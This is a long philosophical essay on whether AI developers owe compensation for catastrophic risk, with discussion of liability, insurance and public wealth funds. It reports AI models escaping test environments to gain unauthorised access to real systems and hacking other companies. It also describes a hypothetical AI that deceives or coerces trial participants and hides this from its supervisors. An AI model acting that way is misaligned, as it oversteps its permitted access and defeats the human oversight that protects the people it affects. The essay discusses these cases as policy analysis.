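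Endörfer uses the example against "ex ante" contractualism. Contractualism is T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ex ante contractualists judge a principle by people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. At that point, someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the chance of $500,000 to the 50 cents. "Ex post" contractualists consider the burden on whoever turns out to be harmed, so they can explain why Jeb should get the larger sum.

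One reply is that most people dislike large risks and so would insist on the $500,000. Endörfer answers that they would still give it up for a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, and that the cost might be small for each person who contributed. But paying $10,000 to each of ten million people would cost $100 billion, while paying the victims would cost an expected $5 million. Even if 100 million passengers shared the cost, each would pay $1,000. The other passengers would have good reason to reject that scheme, so risk aversion answers more of his objection than he acknowledges.

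The callousness objection also applies to the village, though less clearly, because Jeb is alive and needs the money, while a dead villager doesn't. The villager's family would have reason to complain about getting only $1,000. Villagers paid in advance could choose to protect their families by spending the $1,000 on life insurance, which at a fair price would buy a $10 million policy for the year. But some people wouldn't buy insurance, perhaps because they had urgent debts, and their children would bear the result of a choice they didn't make.

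The company could instead pay each villager $500 in advance and $5 million to the family of anyone who dies. The expected total is still $1 million. This need not count as paying twice for the same thing, because the advance payment compensates villagers for being in danger and the later one compensates the family for its own loss. This seems fairer than either of the original schemes, although the arithmetic doesn't make an equal split the right one.

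None of these schemes involves asking the villagers. Suppose one of them would refuse to live near the factory for any sum. The company can't justify overriding that refusal by pointing out that most people would accept $1,000. Hayenhjelm argues that even perfect knowledge of someone's preferences isn't a substitute for consent, because people are entitled to decide for themselves when they know enough to agree.

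But requiring everyone's consent would let any one villager block the factory or demand most of its profits. McCarthy says people who impose risks ought to ask for consent first, unless asking would be too burdensome, but don't always need to get it. His view would require the company to hold a meeting in the village hall, though an airline wouldn't have to consult all ten million people under its flight paths. Even if the villagers refused, the company might be permitted to go ahead. It would have to defend the risk by pointing to the good the medicine does, and couldn't treat the $1,000 as a substitute for their agreement.

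If the factory makes $50 million a year, paying $1 million leaves the company with $49 million and the villagers, at best, no worse off than before. In a real negotiation, the villagers would probably have got a larger share of the benefit. Poor villagers might also accept less than $1,000 for the same risk, which would make it cheaper to build dangerous factories near poor people. Hayenhjelm suggests that anyone who regrets putting a particular group at greater risk should make sure that later policies don't expose the same people again. Under Fletcher's principle of reciprocity, the villagers would have no claim to payment if they imposed similar risks on the factory's owners.

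Ex post contractualism is much stricter when the harm is death, since no payment removes the victim's complaint. Endörfer thinks a risky practice is wrong if we can expect it to kill someone, unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths or comparable harms. Ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules because they save more people than they kill. The village factory might pass this test if its medicine saves lives, but not if it only relieves headaches.

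He counts a harm as expected when each of *n* people has roughly a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it, and he thinks this makes it nearly certain that somebody will. If the risks are independent, the chance is only about 63 per cent. The factory, which exposes 1,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 risk each, falls well below his threshold. But a company that built the same factory beside each of ten such villages would reach the threshold, even though no villager would be in more danger. It is hard to see why the people in the first village would gain a new complaint when the tenth factory opened.

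The calculations change again if the villagers' risks aren't independent. Suppose the only danger is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that would kill all 1,000 of them. Each villager's risk and the expected bill of $1 million are the same as before. But if the explosion happens, the company will owe $10 billion, which it probably doesn't have, and many of the families it would have paid will be dead too. A catastrophe caused by AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale. In such cases a promise to pay afterwards is worth little to the people at risk, and most of them could only ever be compensated in advance.

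## Whether AI developers who act permissibly would owe compensation

Some of the people who build advanced AI think it could do to everyone what the explosion would do to the village. Suppose they are nevertheless right to go on building it. If the backpacker owes something for a permissible break-in, perhaps these developers owe something for a permissible gamble. The argument has four premises:

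1. People have a claim that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent.
2. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, expose people to such a risk without their consent.
3. The companies are justified in doing this, for instance because a less careful developer would otherwise take the lead.
4. Anyone who justifiably infringes a claim owes compensation to the person who holds it.

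If all four are true, the companies owe compensation to everyone they endanger, even though they do nothing wrong.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, come closest to making this argument. They imagine a young girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, she shares the risk whether or not she agrees to it. They think fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk. This applies especially when full compensation after the harm would be impossible because the victim would be dead or the perpetrator would have too little money.

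Their argument rests on fairness, though. They don't claim that building AI infringes anyone's rights, or say who would owe compensation. The first premise comes from McCarthy, and the fourth extends the compensation thesis from losses to risks. The four-step argument is a reconstruction that combines these ideas, applies them to AI companies, and goes further than any of them. Anyone who denies that a mere risk can infringe a right will reject the first premise, and anyone who agrees with Thomson that the trolley driver owes nothing will want exceptions to the fourth.

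### The assumption that building AI is permissible

The chief executive of the AI company Anthropic has defended its work on roughly the grounds in the third premise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a careful company whose rivals copy its safety practices can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company.

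In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) argues that the companies are not justified. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also endangers eight billion people. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the danger, and the companies have asked almost none of those people for permission.

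Some people would accept a risk of that size for the sake of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström cites, would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

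The argument about compensation doesn't depend on who is right about this. If Häggström is right, the companies should stop, and they would owe any compensation as wrongdoers. Paying wouldn't make their work permissible, just as offering each passenger $100 wouldn't entitle the driver to jump the bridge over their objections. The argument matters most to people who think the companies should continue and infer from this that nobody can have a claim against them.

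### What developers say about the danger

The best evidence for the second premise comes from the companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

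Hubinger was agreeing with Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at the two companies. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that both companies announced that summer that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. After one such incident at OpenAI, Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better behaved group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

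Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check against past cases. But the second premise could be true even if the risk were much lower. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the annual risk the factory imposed on the villagers. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, everyone on Earth would still be in about the same position as the villagers.

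The estimate raises a different difficulty because it covers the danger from AI in general, without separating out any one company's share. Amodei also objects to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices could make it very small. That is a reason for hope, but it doesn't help the companies avoid owing compensation, because if the risk depends on their choices, they are more clearly the ones imposing it.

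### How far AI development resembles the cabin

Unlike the backpacker, who did nothing to cause the blizzard, the AI companies helped create the race that they give as a reason for building AI. In Häggström's summary of their history, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each company may have hoped to make things safer, but each also added to the competition the others faced.

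In this respect the companies resemble a hiker who set out despite a storm warning. The law may still allow such a hiker to enter the cabin. But the more the companies are to blame for the race, the less we can infer from what they owe about what blameless people owe.

AI companies also have far more time than Feinberg's backpacker, who has to decide while freezing and stays for three days. They have been building AI for years, so they can set money aside or change how fast they go. A company that keeps releasing dangerous models is more like Lomasky's thrill-seeker, who had broken into forty-three cabins, than like the backpacker.

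The cabin's owner was away and couldn't be asked, but the companies could ask the public. They can't get consent from all eight billion people, and Häggström accepts that requiring it would give each person a veto over almost any large project. He thinks the companies need collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Amodei agrees at least that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". Thomson thought the father driving his sick child to hospital should ask his neighbour before ruining the neighbour's plantings if there was time. If the companies have a similar duty and don't ask, the third premise may be false for that reason alone.

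These differences strengthen the case for making the companies pay, but they also make it harder to believe that the companies are acting permissibly. If we assume that they are, their foresight and profits still count in favour of payment, but we can't also treat their part in the race as a wrong.

The stakes also differ, since Feinberg's backpacker sacrifices furniture to save a life, while the companies put lives at risk. The public therefore resembles the hiker asleep in the loft more closely than the cabin's owner. If the backpacker knows that the hiker is there and that they will both freeze without a fire, lighting one may be permissible even if it could burn the cabin down, and it is hard to see why the backpacker should pay the hiker for the risk. A defender of the companies can say that we are all in the hiker's position.

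### Whether people's share of the benefits counts as payment

Bostrom (2026) makes a case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives. He concludes that, if we consider only the interests of people who already exist, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls arguing for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But if Bostrom is right about the odds, the companies seem to have already given people more than they have taken.

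Sometimes a benefit does cancel a debt. If the backpacker's fire kept the cabin's pipes from freezing and saved the owner $2,000, it would be odd for the owner to demand $900 for the chairs. So the reply could succeed, but only if the person who bears the risk also receives a large enough benefit.

The benefit needed to compensate someone for the risk depends partly on their age. Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of killing everyone now, and we count only years of life. A child who could otherwise expect 70 more years would need to gain about 8 years if things go well to offset the risk. Someone with only 5 years left would need to gain about 7 months. A cure for ageing would easily compensate both, but a cure for one disease of old age might compensate only the older person.

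The benefits also have to reach the girl in Azerbaijan. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American public funds. She would get nothing from those funds unless the United States chose to share them. The same is true of Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for Americans to own half of these companies. According to *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026), Sanders wants to take back what the companies stole, which is a different reason for making them pay than the risk they impose.

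The companies also can't count everything they sell as compensation. If a baker's van crashes into your house, the baker can't deduct the value of the bread you have bought from what he owes you, because you paid for it. Similarly, an AI subscription compensates a customer only to the extent that it is worth more to them than its price. Benefits that people get without paying the companies, such as cheaper medicine, are better candidates for compensation. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for the wider good they do, could discourage valuable experiments.

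A company that wants to count a future cure as compensation also has to accept that the cure may never come. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, warns against assuming that developers can accurately predict AI's benefits when their lawyers will say that its harms were impossible to predict. The paper goes too far when it adds that developers have already admitted that the harms outweigh any benefits. Amodei admits that the risks are serious but thinks careful development is worth them.

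Another version of the reply is that everyone shares the risk, since the developers and their families would die too. On Fletcher's principle, however, compensation depends on whether the victims impose a comparable risk in return. The girl in Azerbaijan doesn't endanger anyone in San Francisco by going to school. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that other scholars have used Fletcher's framework to recommend strict liability (liability without fault) for AI.

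So the reply works only for people who can expect to gain enough from AI to make up for the danger, and the companies can't assume that this includes everyone. If they made sure it did, they would be doing what Bostrom and colleagues ask.

### Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Developers often say that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same systems. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers who see the danger clearly carry on for this reason. If somebody else would build them, perhaps no single company makes anyone worse off, so there is nothing to compensate.

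Suppose two hikers reach the cabin together and one burns the chairs, but the other would have burned them otherwise. The hiker who burned them still owes the owner for them, even though the owner would have lost them either way. It would be absurd if the owner could collect from nobody because two people were willing to burn the chairs. For the same reason, five AI companies can't each avoid a debt by arguing that the other four would have done the same. Häggström makes the related point about blame that explaining why the companies race does not excuse them.

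Amodei's argument is different and better, because he thinks a careful company reduces the danger. If a passenger takes the wheel of a bus from a drunk driver on a mountain road, the other passengers are still in some danger, but the new driver owes them nothing and deserves their thanks. If a company is like that driver, the answer about the two hikers fails, because the people the company endangers would have been in more danger without it.

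Suppose the risk of AI killing everyone would be 12% if only a careless company built it, 6% if only a careful company did, and 10% if both did, because the careless company would copy some of its rival's safety methods. The careful company's involvement then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, from 12% to 10%, and the careless company's raises it by 4, from 6% to 10%. If each company owes compensation only for the risk it adds, the careless one owes for 4 points, the careful one owes nothing, and nobody owes for the other 6.

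The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing joint costs, avoids this gap. It averages what each company adds across the two orders in which they could have started. The careful company adds 6 points if it starts first and removes 2 if it starts second, for an average of 2. The careless company adds 12 if it starts first and 4 if it starts second, for an average of 8. Together they pay for all 10 points, and the careful company owes a fifth of the total even though it makes everyone safer.

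That seems unfair if the careless company started first and would never have stopped, because the careful company would be paying partly for events that didn't happen. But if the careful company joined early and its success drew the careless one in, it should arguably pay for more than a fifth. So we need to know who started the race as well as who is now the most careful.

It is hard to tell whether this defence applies to real companies. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also accelerates the field. Acceleration can hurt some people even when it lowers the overall risk. An 85-year-old might be in no danger from a careless company that needed another thirty years to develop the technology, but in some danger from a race that ends in three. At most a few companies can be safer than the developers who would replace them,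 so this defence can't cover the whole industry.

A company's reason for building AI therefore affects what it owes, and Amodei gives two reasons. If building AI is justified because it makes everyone safer, the company may owe little or nothing. The case for compensation is much stronger if the justification is that AI will bring great benefits, because the company has then made people bear a risk for the sake of those benefits.

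### Permission from governments

Democratically elected governments allow companies to build frontier AI, so a company might argue that the public has agreed to the risk through its representatives.

But permission to impose a loss on someone usually doesn't settle who should bear it. An elected government can build a road through someone's house, but it still has to compensate the owner. If a vote doesn't cancel that debt, the absence of a law against frontier AI doesn't cancel any debt its developers owe. Häggström also argues that there has not yet been real democratic consent, because no country has held an election in which well-informed voters decided the question. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

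Even a well-informed American electorate could speak only for Americans. The girl in Azerbaijan has no vote in the United States, where the leading companies are. And Americans don't seem to have waived payment. In one survey, 69% supported making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). They may want the stock for reasons unrelated to risk, but it would be strange to say they are content to receive nothing.

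So this reply fails to show that nobody owes compensation, but it is a better argument that governments should pay part of it. If a government encourages companies to race because it wants the country to win, it shares in imposing the risk.

### Whether anything is due before harm occurs

AI has not killed everyone and may never do so. On McCarthy's view, the backpacker owed the hiker in the loft only a guarantee of compensation, and owed nothing more once the hiker woke up unhurt.

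No company can guarantee compensation for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or collect it. If a company owes people either that guarantee or a substitute, it has to provide the substitute beforehand, because a company that waits to see whether extinction happens will never pay. This is why Bostrom and colleagues think compensation for the risk itself matters most when full compensation for the harm is impossible.

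That answers people who accept a debt in principle but want to postpone it, but not people who think a risk takes nothing from anyone who survives it. They can say that a guarantee matters only because of the loss it would cover, and that without a loss there is no debt. Spafford's version of the compensation thesis supports their view, because it applies only when an infringement has imposed a cost. To reject their view, we have to say that the girl in Azerbaijan is entitled to something for having been put at risk in someone else's gamble, even if the gamble succeeds and she never hears of it. Many people will find that plausible, but the cabin case doesn't establish it, because the cabin's owner did lose the furniture.

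### Who would have to pay

The company is the most obvious party to owe compensation. It decides to train the models, controls how carefully it does so and collects the revenue, so it would be liable whether the duty to compensate falls on whoever does the damage or on whoever benefits.

Steel proposes that the people whose interests justify an infringement should pay for it. If AI's benefits to humanity justify the risk, this proposal implies that almost everyone both owes compensation and is owed it. Most of these debts would cancel out, leaving the people who gain most from AI to pay those who gain least. A rich user whose cancer AI cures might then owe something to the girl in Azerbaijan, even though the user did not help develop AI.

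If an AI company had to pay compensation, its investors would automatically bear part of the loss, because the debt would lower the value of their shares. But someone who had bought shares early and already sold them at a huge profit would lose nothing. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal that would let the public invest in AI companies, finds it hard to accept such windfalls for people who have made human extinction more likely. On a restitution view, early investors owe compensation out of their gains even after they have sold. Someone who buys a few shares through a pension fund after the companies go public has much less to give back and little influence over what the companies do.

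Executives are more likely than ordinary shareholders to owe compensation personally, because they have the most influence over how fast a company moves, and the heads of the leading companies have talked about the danger for years. Customers help fund the work, but each one contributes very little, and the company could pass part of the cost of compensation on to them through higher prices. Governments owe something to the extent that they promote the race for their own ends. Fortune says the Trump administration is keen to win the race against Chinese AI companies. If the national interest justifies the risk to people in other countries, the nation should help compensate them.

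### What an employee would owe

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data. If employees owe compensation in proportion to how much their work adds to the risk, someone in Coxon's old job owes more than someone in Hubinger's, and a safety researcher may owe nothing. Job titles are only a rough guide, though, because safety research could add to the danger if it lets a company release a more powerful model sooner.

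Resigning doesn't settle the debt for earlier work. A backpacker who leaves after one night still owes for the chairs they burned that night.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith explains his 2025 decision to join Anthropic and help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like. Even if it were harmful overall, he thinks working there could be right if his own work did good. The same reasoning suggests that employees' debts should depend on their own work and not simply on who employs them. This reasoning doesn't help engineers who say the company would have hired someone else to do the same harmful job, since they are in the position of the two hikers.

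Ranking people by how much they know about the danger gives a different order. Hubinger has studied it closely, while a new engineer may never have thought about it. On Vallentyne's view of blameless intrusions, people owe only for harm they are responsible for, which normally means harm they could have foreseen. But an engineer at a company whose chief executive publishes essays about losing control of AI could easily have foreseen this harm. So lack of knowledge can excuse a few people, perhaps the cooks and cleaners, but differences in knowledge are a poor basis for dividing the debt among the rest. Charging people more for knowing more would also penalise them for studying the danger.

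An employee's pay measures what they gain, and someone with shares in the company may become very rich if the gamble succeeds. Carlsmith also worries that salary and equity can distort people's judgment about whether to push for safety. But pay may not reflect how much someone adds to the risk, since an early office manager may hold more shares than the researcher who designed the most dangerous model. Part of any salary is also a fair wage for the work. The most reasonable view is probably that employees owe compensation only if their work foreseeably adds to the risk, that they owe more the more they add to it, and that nobody owes more than they have gained. Without that limit, one person's share of the compensation for a risk to eight billion people could easily exceed their lifetime earnings.

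If the company pays in full, its employees owe the public nothing more, just as the backpacker owes nothing more once an insurer has covered the bill. If the company pays too little, employees' personal debts matter, and an engineer who believes the argument could give away part of their shares. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), which proposes that AI firms commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits, treats such payments as donations. But an engineer who is paying a debt has to pay the people they owe, whereas a donor can usually choose who receives the money.

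### Who would be owed

Bostrom and colleagues say that at least everyone alive when the dangerous transition to superintelligence occurs is entitled to a share. Some of them may have given up their claims. A researcher who knows the risk and chooses to build AI anyway has consented to it personally, though not on behalf of their children. A patient with a fatal disease might also welcome the gamble. But most people have never had the chance to agree or refuse, and some, like the girl in Azerbaijan, can't waive their claims because they don't know they have them.

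Compensation is harder to apply to people who don't yet exist. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that ten million billion people could live on Earth in the future. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, which may be the worst thing about it. But if a claim needs someone to hold it, people who never exist have no claim to compensation. Their potential number is still a reason not to take the risk.

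People born after a safe transition don't seem to be owed compensation either, at least not for the risk of death, because the danger will have passed before they exist. Many of them would also never have been born without AI, since it will have changed where their parents lived and whom they met. But children born while the danger continues bear the risk from birth, so a company that paid everyone alive today would still owe something to a child born next year.

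## How compensation for catastrophic AI risk could be paid

A court can make a company pay for a disaster only if the company still has money and somebody is left to collect it. If an AI system killed a million people, its developer would owe $10 trillion at $10 million per death, which no company or insurer could pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in Noema that a company certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate.

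Companies that will never pay for a catastrophe have too little reason to prevent one, and the people who bear the risk get nothing for bearing it. A tax on dangerous models could solve the first problem no matter how the government spent the money. To compensate people for the risk, a payment has to reach those who are exposed, match the danger they face and come from whoever put them in danger.

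The hardest part is paying enough to match the danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensation for a one in a million chance of killing everyone would be $10 per person, or $80 billion in all. For a 10% chance, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave as a minimum, it would be $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion, which is dozens of times what the world produces in a year. The $10 million figure comes from much smaller risks, so we shouldn't take the second total literally. But if the danger is anywhere near that large, nobody could fully compensate the people exposed to it.

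### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money after accidents small enough for a company to pay for. Under current American law, people injured by an AI system generally have to show that its developer failed to take some reasonable precaution. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, declining to build the system doesn't count as one. Weil would instead make developers strictly liable, as the law already does for abnormally dangerous activities like blasting. Courts would add punitive damages, beyond the victim's loss, when an accident suggests that the same system could easily have caused a catastrophe.

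In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

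However, $2 billion covers the whole expected cost only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. Suppose deploying a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected cost of $1 billion. If a related accident that the developer could pay for has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the developer will usually pay nothing, so the extra damages when it does happen must be $100 billion. If the accident had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the extra damages would be $10 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay, just as it couldn't pay for the catastrophe itself.

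Weil accepts that the scheme works badly if near misses are rare, but recent events suggest that they may not be. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that AI agents have hacked government websites and companies, and that in July OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company on its own. However, developers might learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk.

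In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that juries' estimates of that larger risk would vary wildly, and that developers might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of it, and that a jury at least sees how the system failed.

Weil's extra damages also face legal obstacles. American courts are reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the victim's actual loss, and in the clinical trial the extra damages are 200 times the loss. Courts also award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is a particular problem here because a developer who was justified in taking a risk was neither malicious nor reckless. Since Weil's extra damages are a charge for the risk, a legislature that adopted them might do better to call them something other than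 punitive damages.

Even then, the charge would not cover all that developers contribute to the danger. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that, although Meta helped speed up the race.

The proposal is much better at deterring developers than at compensating the public. It takes the money from the right companies, in amounts that roughly match the risk, but it gives $20 million to each trial participant and nothing to the billions of other people the same system endangered. A legislature could fix this by paying the extra damages into a fund for everyone. In the $10 trillion example, $100 billion would come to $12.50 a person. Each person would get it only if the 1-in-100 accident happened, so the expected payment would be 12.5 cents, which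 is each person's share of the expected loss. If the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, nobody would receive anything.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay before anything goes wrong. In an earlier proposal for disasters that insurers can still cover, Trout would make developers strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout thinks the most successful developers are likely to be the ones who most underestimate the danger, so it helps to have an insurer price the risk.

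Trout takes the model from nuclear power. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the owners of nuclear reactors have to pay after an accident but requires them to give up most of their legal defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes how the money would be raised:

1. The owner of the plant carries $500 million of private insurance for each site.
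2. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This adds about $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to pay more.

The scheme worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't need, and some did. The insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. They paid about $71 million altogether, including the cost of lawsuits.

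A much larger accident would be harder to pay for. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the limit for a similar American accident involving three reactors is $47.8 billion. The reactor owners could also take more than six years to pay their share, because the law caps their annual payments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as covering the losses above the industry's share. But the act doesn't specify where that money would come from, and Congress would have to approve it, so victims have no guarantee of payment above the limit.

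An AI version would have fewer companies to share the cost. If five developers each promised $100 billion, they could cover a twentieth of a $10 trillion loss. A disaster caused by one of them would probably also sharply lower the share prices of the other four just when they had to pay. Trout and colleagues suggest adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put money into a trust and lose it if a specified disaster happens. The money for victims would then be safe if the developer went bankrupt, but such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

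For now, private insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. A few specialist insurers cover AI failures, for up to $50 million. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the conditions that insurers traditionally look for, including a limit on the largest possible loss, which AI plainly doesn't have. If a government made catastrophe insurance compulsory now without providing some of it, developers would probably have to stop.

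Weil thinks a developer shouldn't deploy a system if it can neither persuade an insurer to cover it at an affordable price nor raise enough money to cover it itself. He objects to the nuclear model because its cap on liability passes the cost of the worst disasters to the public. He argues that AI developers need to worry about the worst cases because nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, whereas regulators know how to make a reactor safe. He adds that the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people.

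Insurance would partly meet the demand for compensation. It would pay the survivors of a limited AI disaster, mostly with money from the industry. But it would pay nothing to people who were endangered and not hurt, or to anyone if humanity went extinct.

For risks that no insurer could cover, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the run's estimated danger. The estimates would come from regular surveys of experts, including the developers. To encourage honest answers, the survey would reward respondents whose answers turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee.

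Trout acknowledges that a government couldn't pay anyone after extinction either, so the fee for that risk is a tax. He recommends spending the proceeds on safety research, with the government adding money to the projects that developers choose to fund. The research might make everyone safer, but the money would go back to the industry that owed it, and the people put at risk would still not be compensated.

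The fee would be better compensation if the government divided it equally among the people at risk. For a training run with a one in a million chance of killing everyone, the developer would pay $80 billion and each person would receive $10. Delivering $10 to someone in a village in Azerbaijan might be expensive, but making fewer, larger payments would solve that.

### Profit pledges and public wealth funds

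AI companies and politicians have shown more interest in sharing the profits. The pledge in *The Windfall Clause* covers only profits too large for a company to earn without a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the harm done by the AI that produced the profits.

A promise by AI companies to share their profits would reach more of the people at risk than a national scheme, but profits are a poor measure of danger. A company that built reckless models and then went bankrupt would owe nothing, while a careful company that cured cancer might owe billions. And although companies would make the promise in advance, they would pay only if AI succeeded, so people who died in a catastrophe, or of old age while waiting, would get no compensation for the risk they bore.

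Public wealth funds could pay sooner. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed one in April 2026. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give every citizen a share in the growth of AI, because wealth will increasingly go to people who "own the robots". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer to donate between 1% and 5% of the company. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was staying out of the proposed fund. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public half of the major companies and create a $7 trillion fund, according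 to Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

If half of these companies is worth $7 trillion, 5% of them is worth $700 billion. The table shows what each stake would be worth per person and the risk of death it would offset at $10 million a life.

| Stake | Shared among 340 million Americans | Shared among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | About $2,060 each, for a risk of 1 in 4,900 | About $88 each, for a risk of 1 in 114,000 |
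| 50% | About $20,600 each, for a risk of 1 in 490 | $875 each, for a risk of 1 in 11,400 |

Even half of the companies, shared among everyone, would compensate people for slightly less than one year of the danger the medicine factory posed to its village. Hubinger's estimate is more than a thousand times higher.

The money would at least come from the companies and their current shareholders, though only Americans would be sure of a share. Supporters also want the funds to make up for lost wages and growing inequality. If a citizen's dividend replaces wages lost to AI, the company can't also count that money as compensation for endangering the citizen's life.

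A fund that keeps its shares has the same weakness as the Windfall Clause, because the shares would be worthless after a catastrophe. For people to benefit while they are still in danger, the fund would have to sell some shares and pay out the money now.

### What the law provides in late 2026

Existing liability law mostly compensates people after they have been harmed. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if they weren't careless. Inside Privacy explains that it now covers AI and other software, and that people can also claim for psychological harm. It applies to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, but Drug & Device Law Blog (2026) reports that in September only three of the 27 member states had written it into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive doesn't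 cover money that an AI agent loses for a customer.

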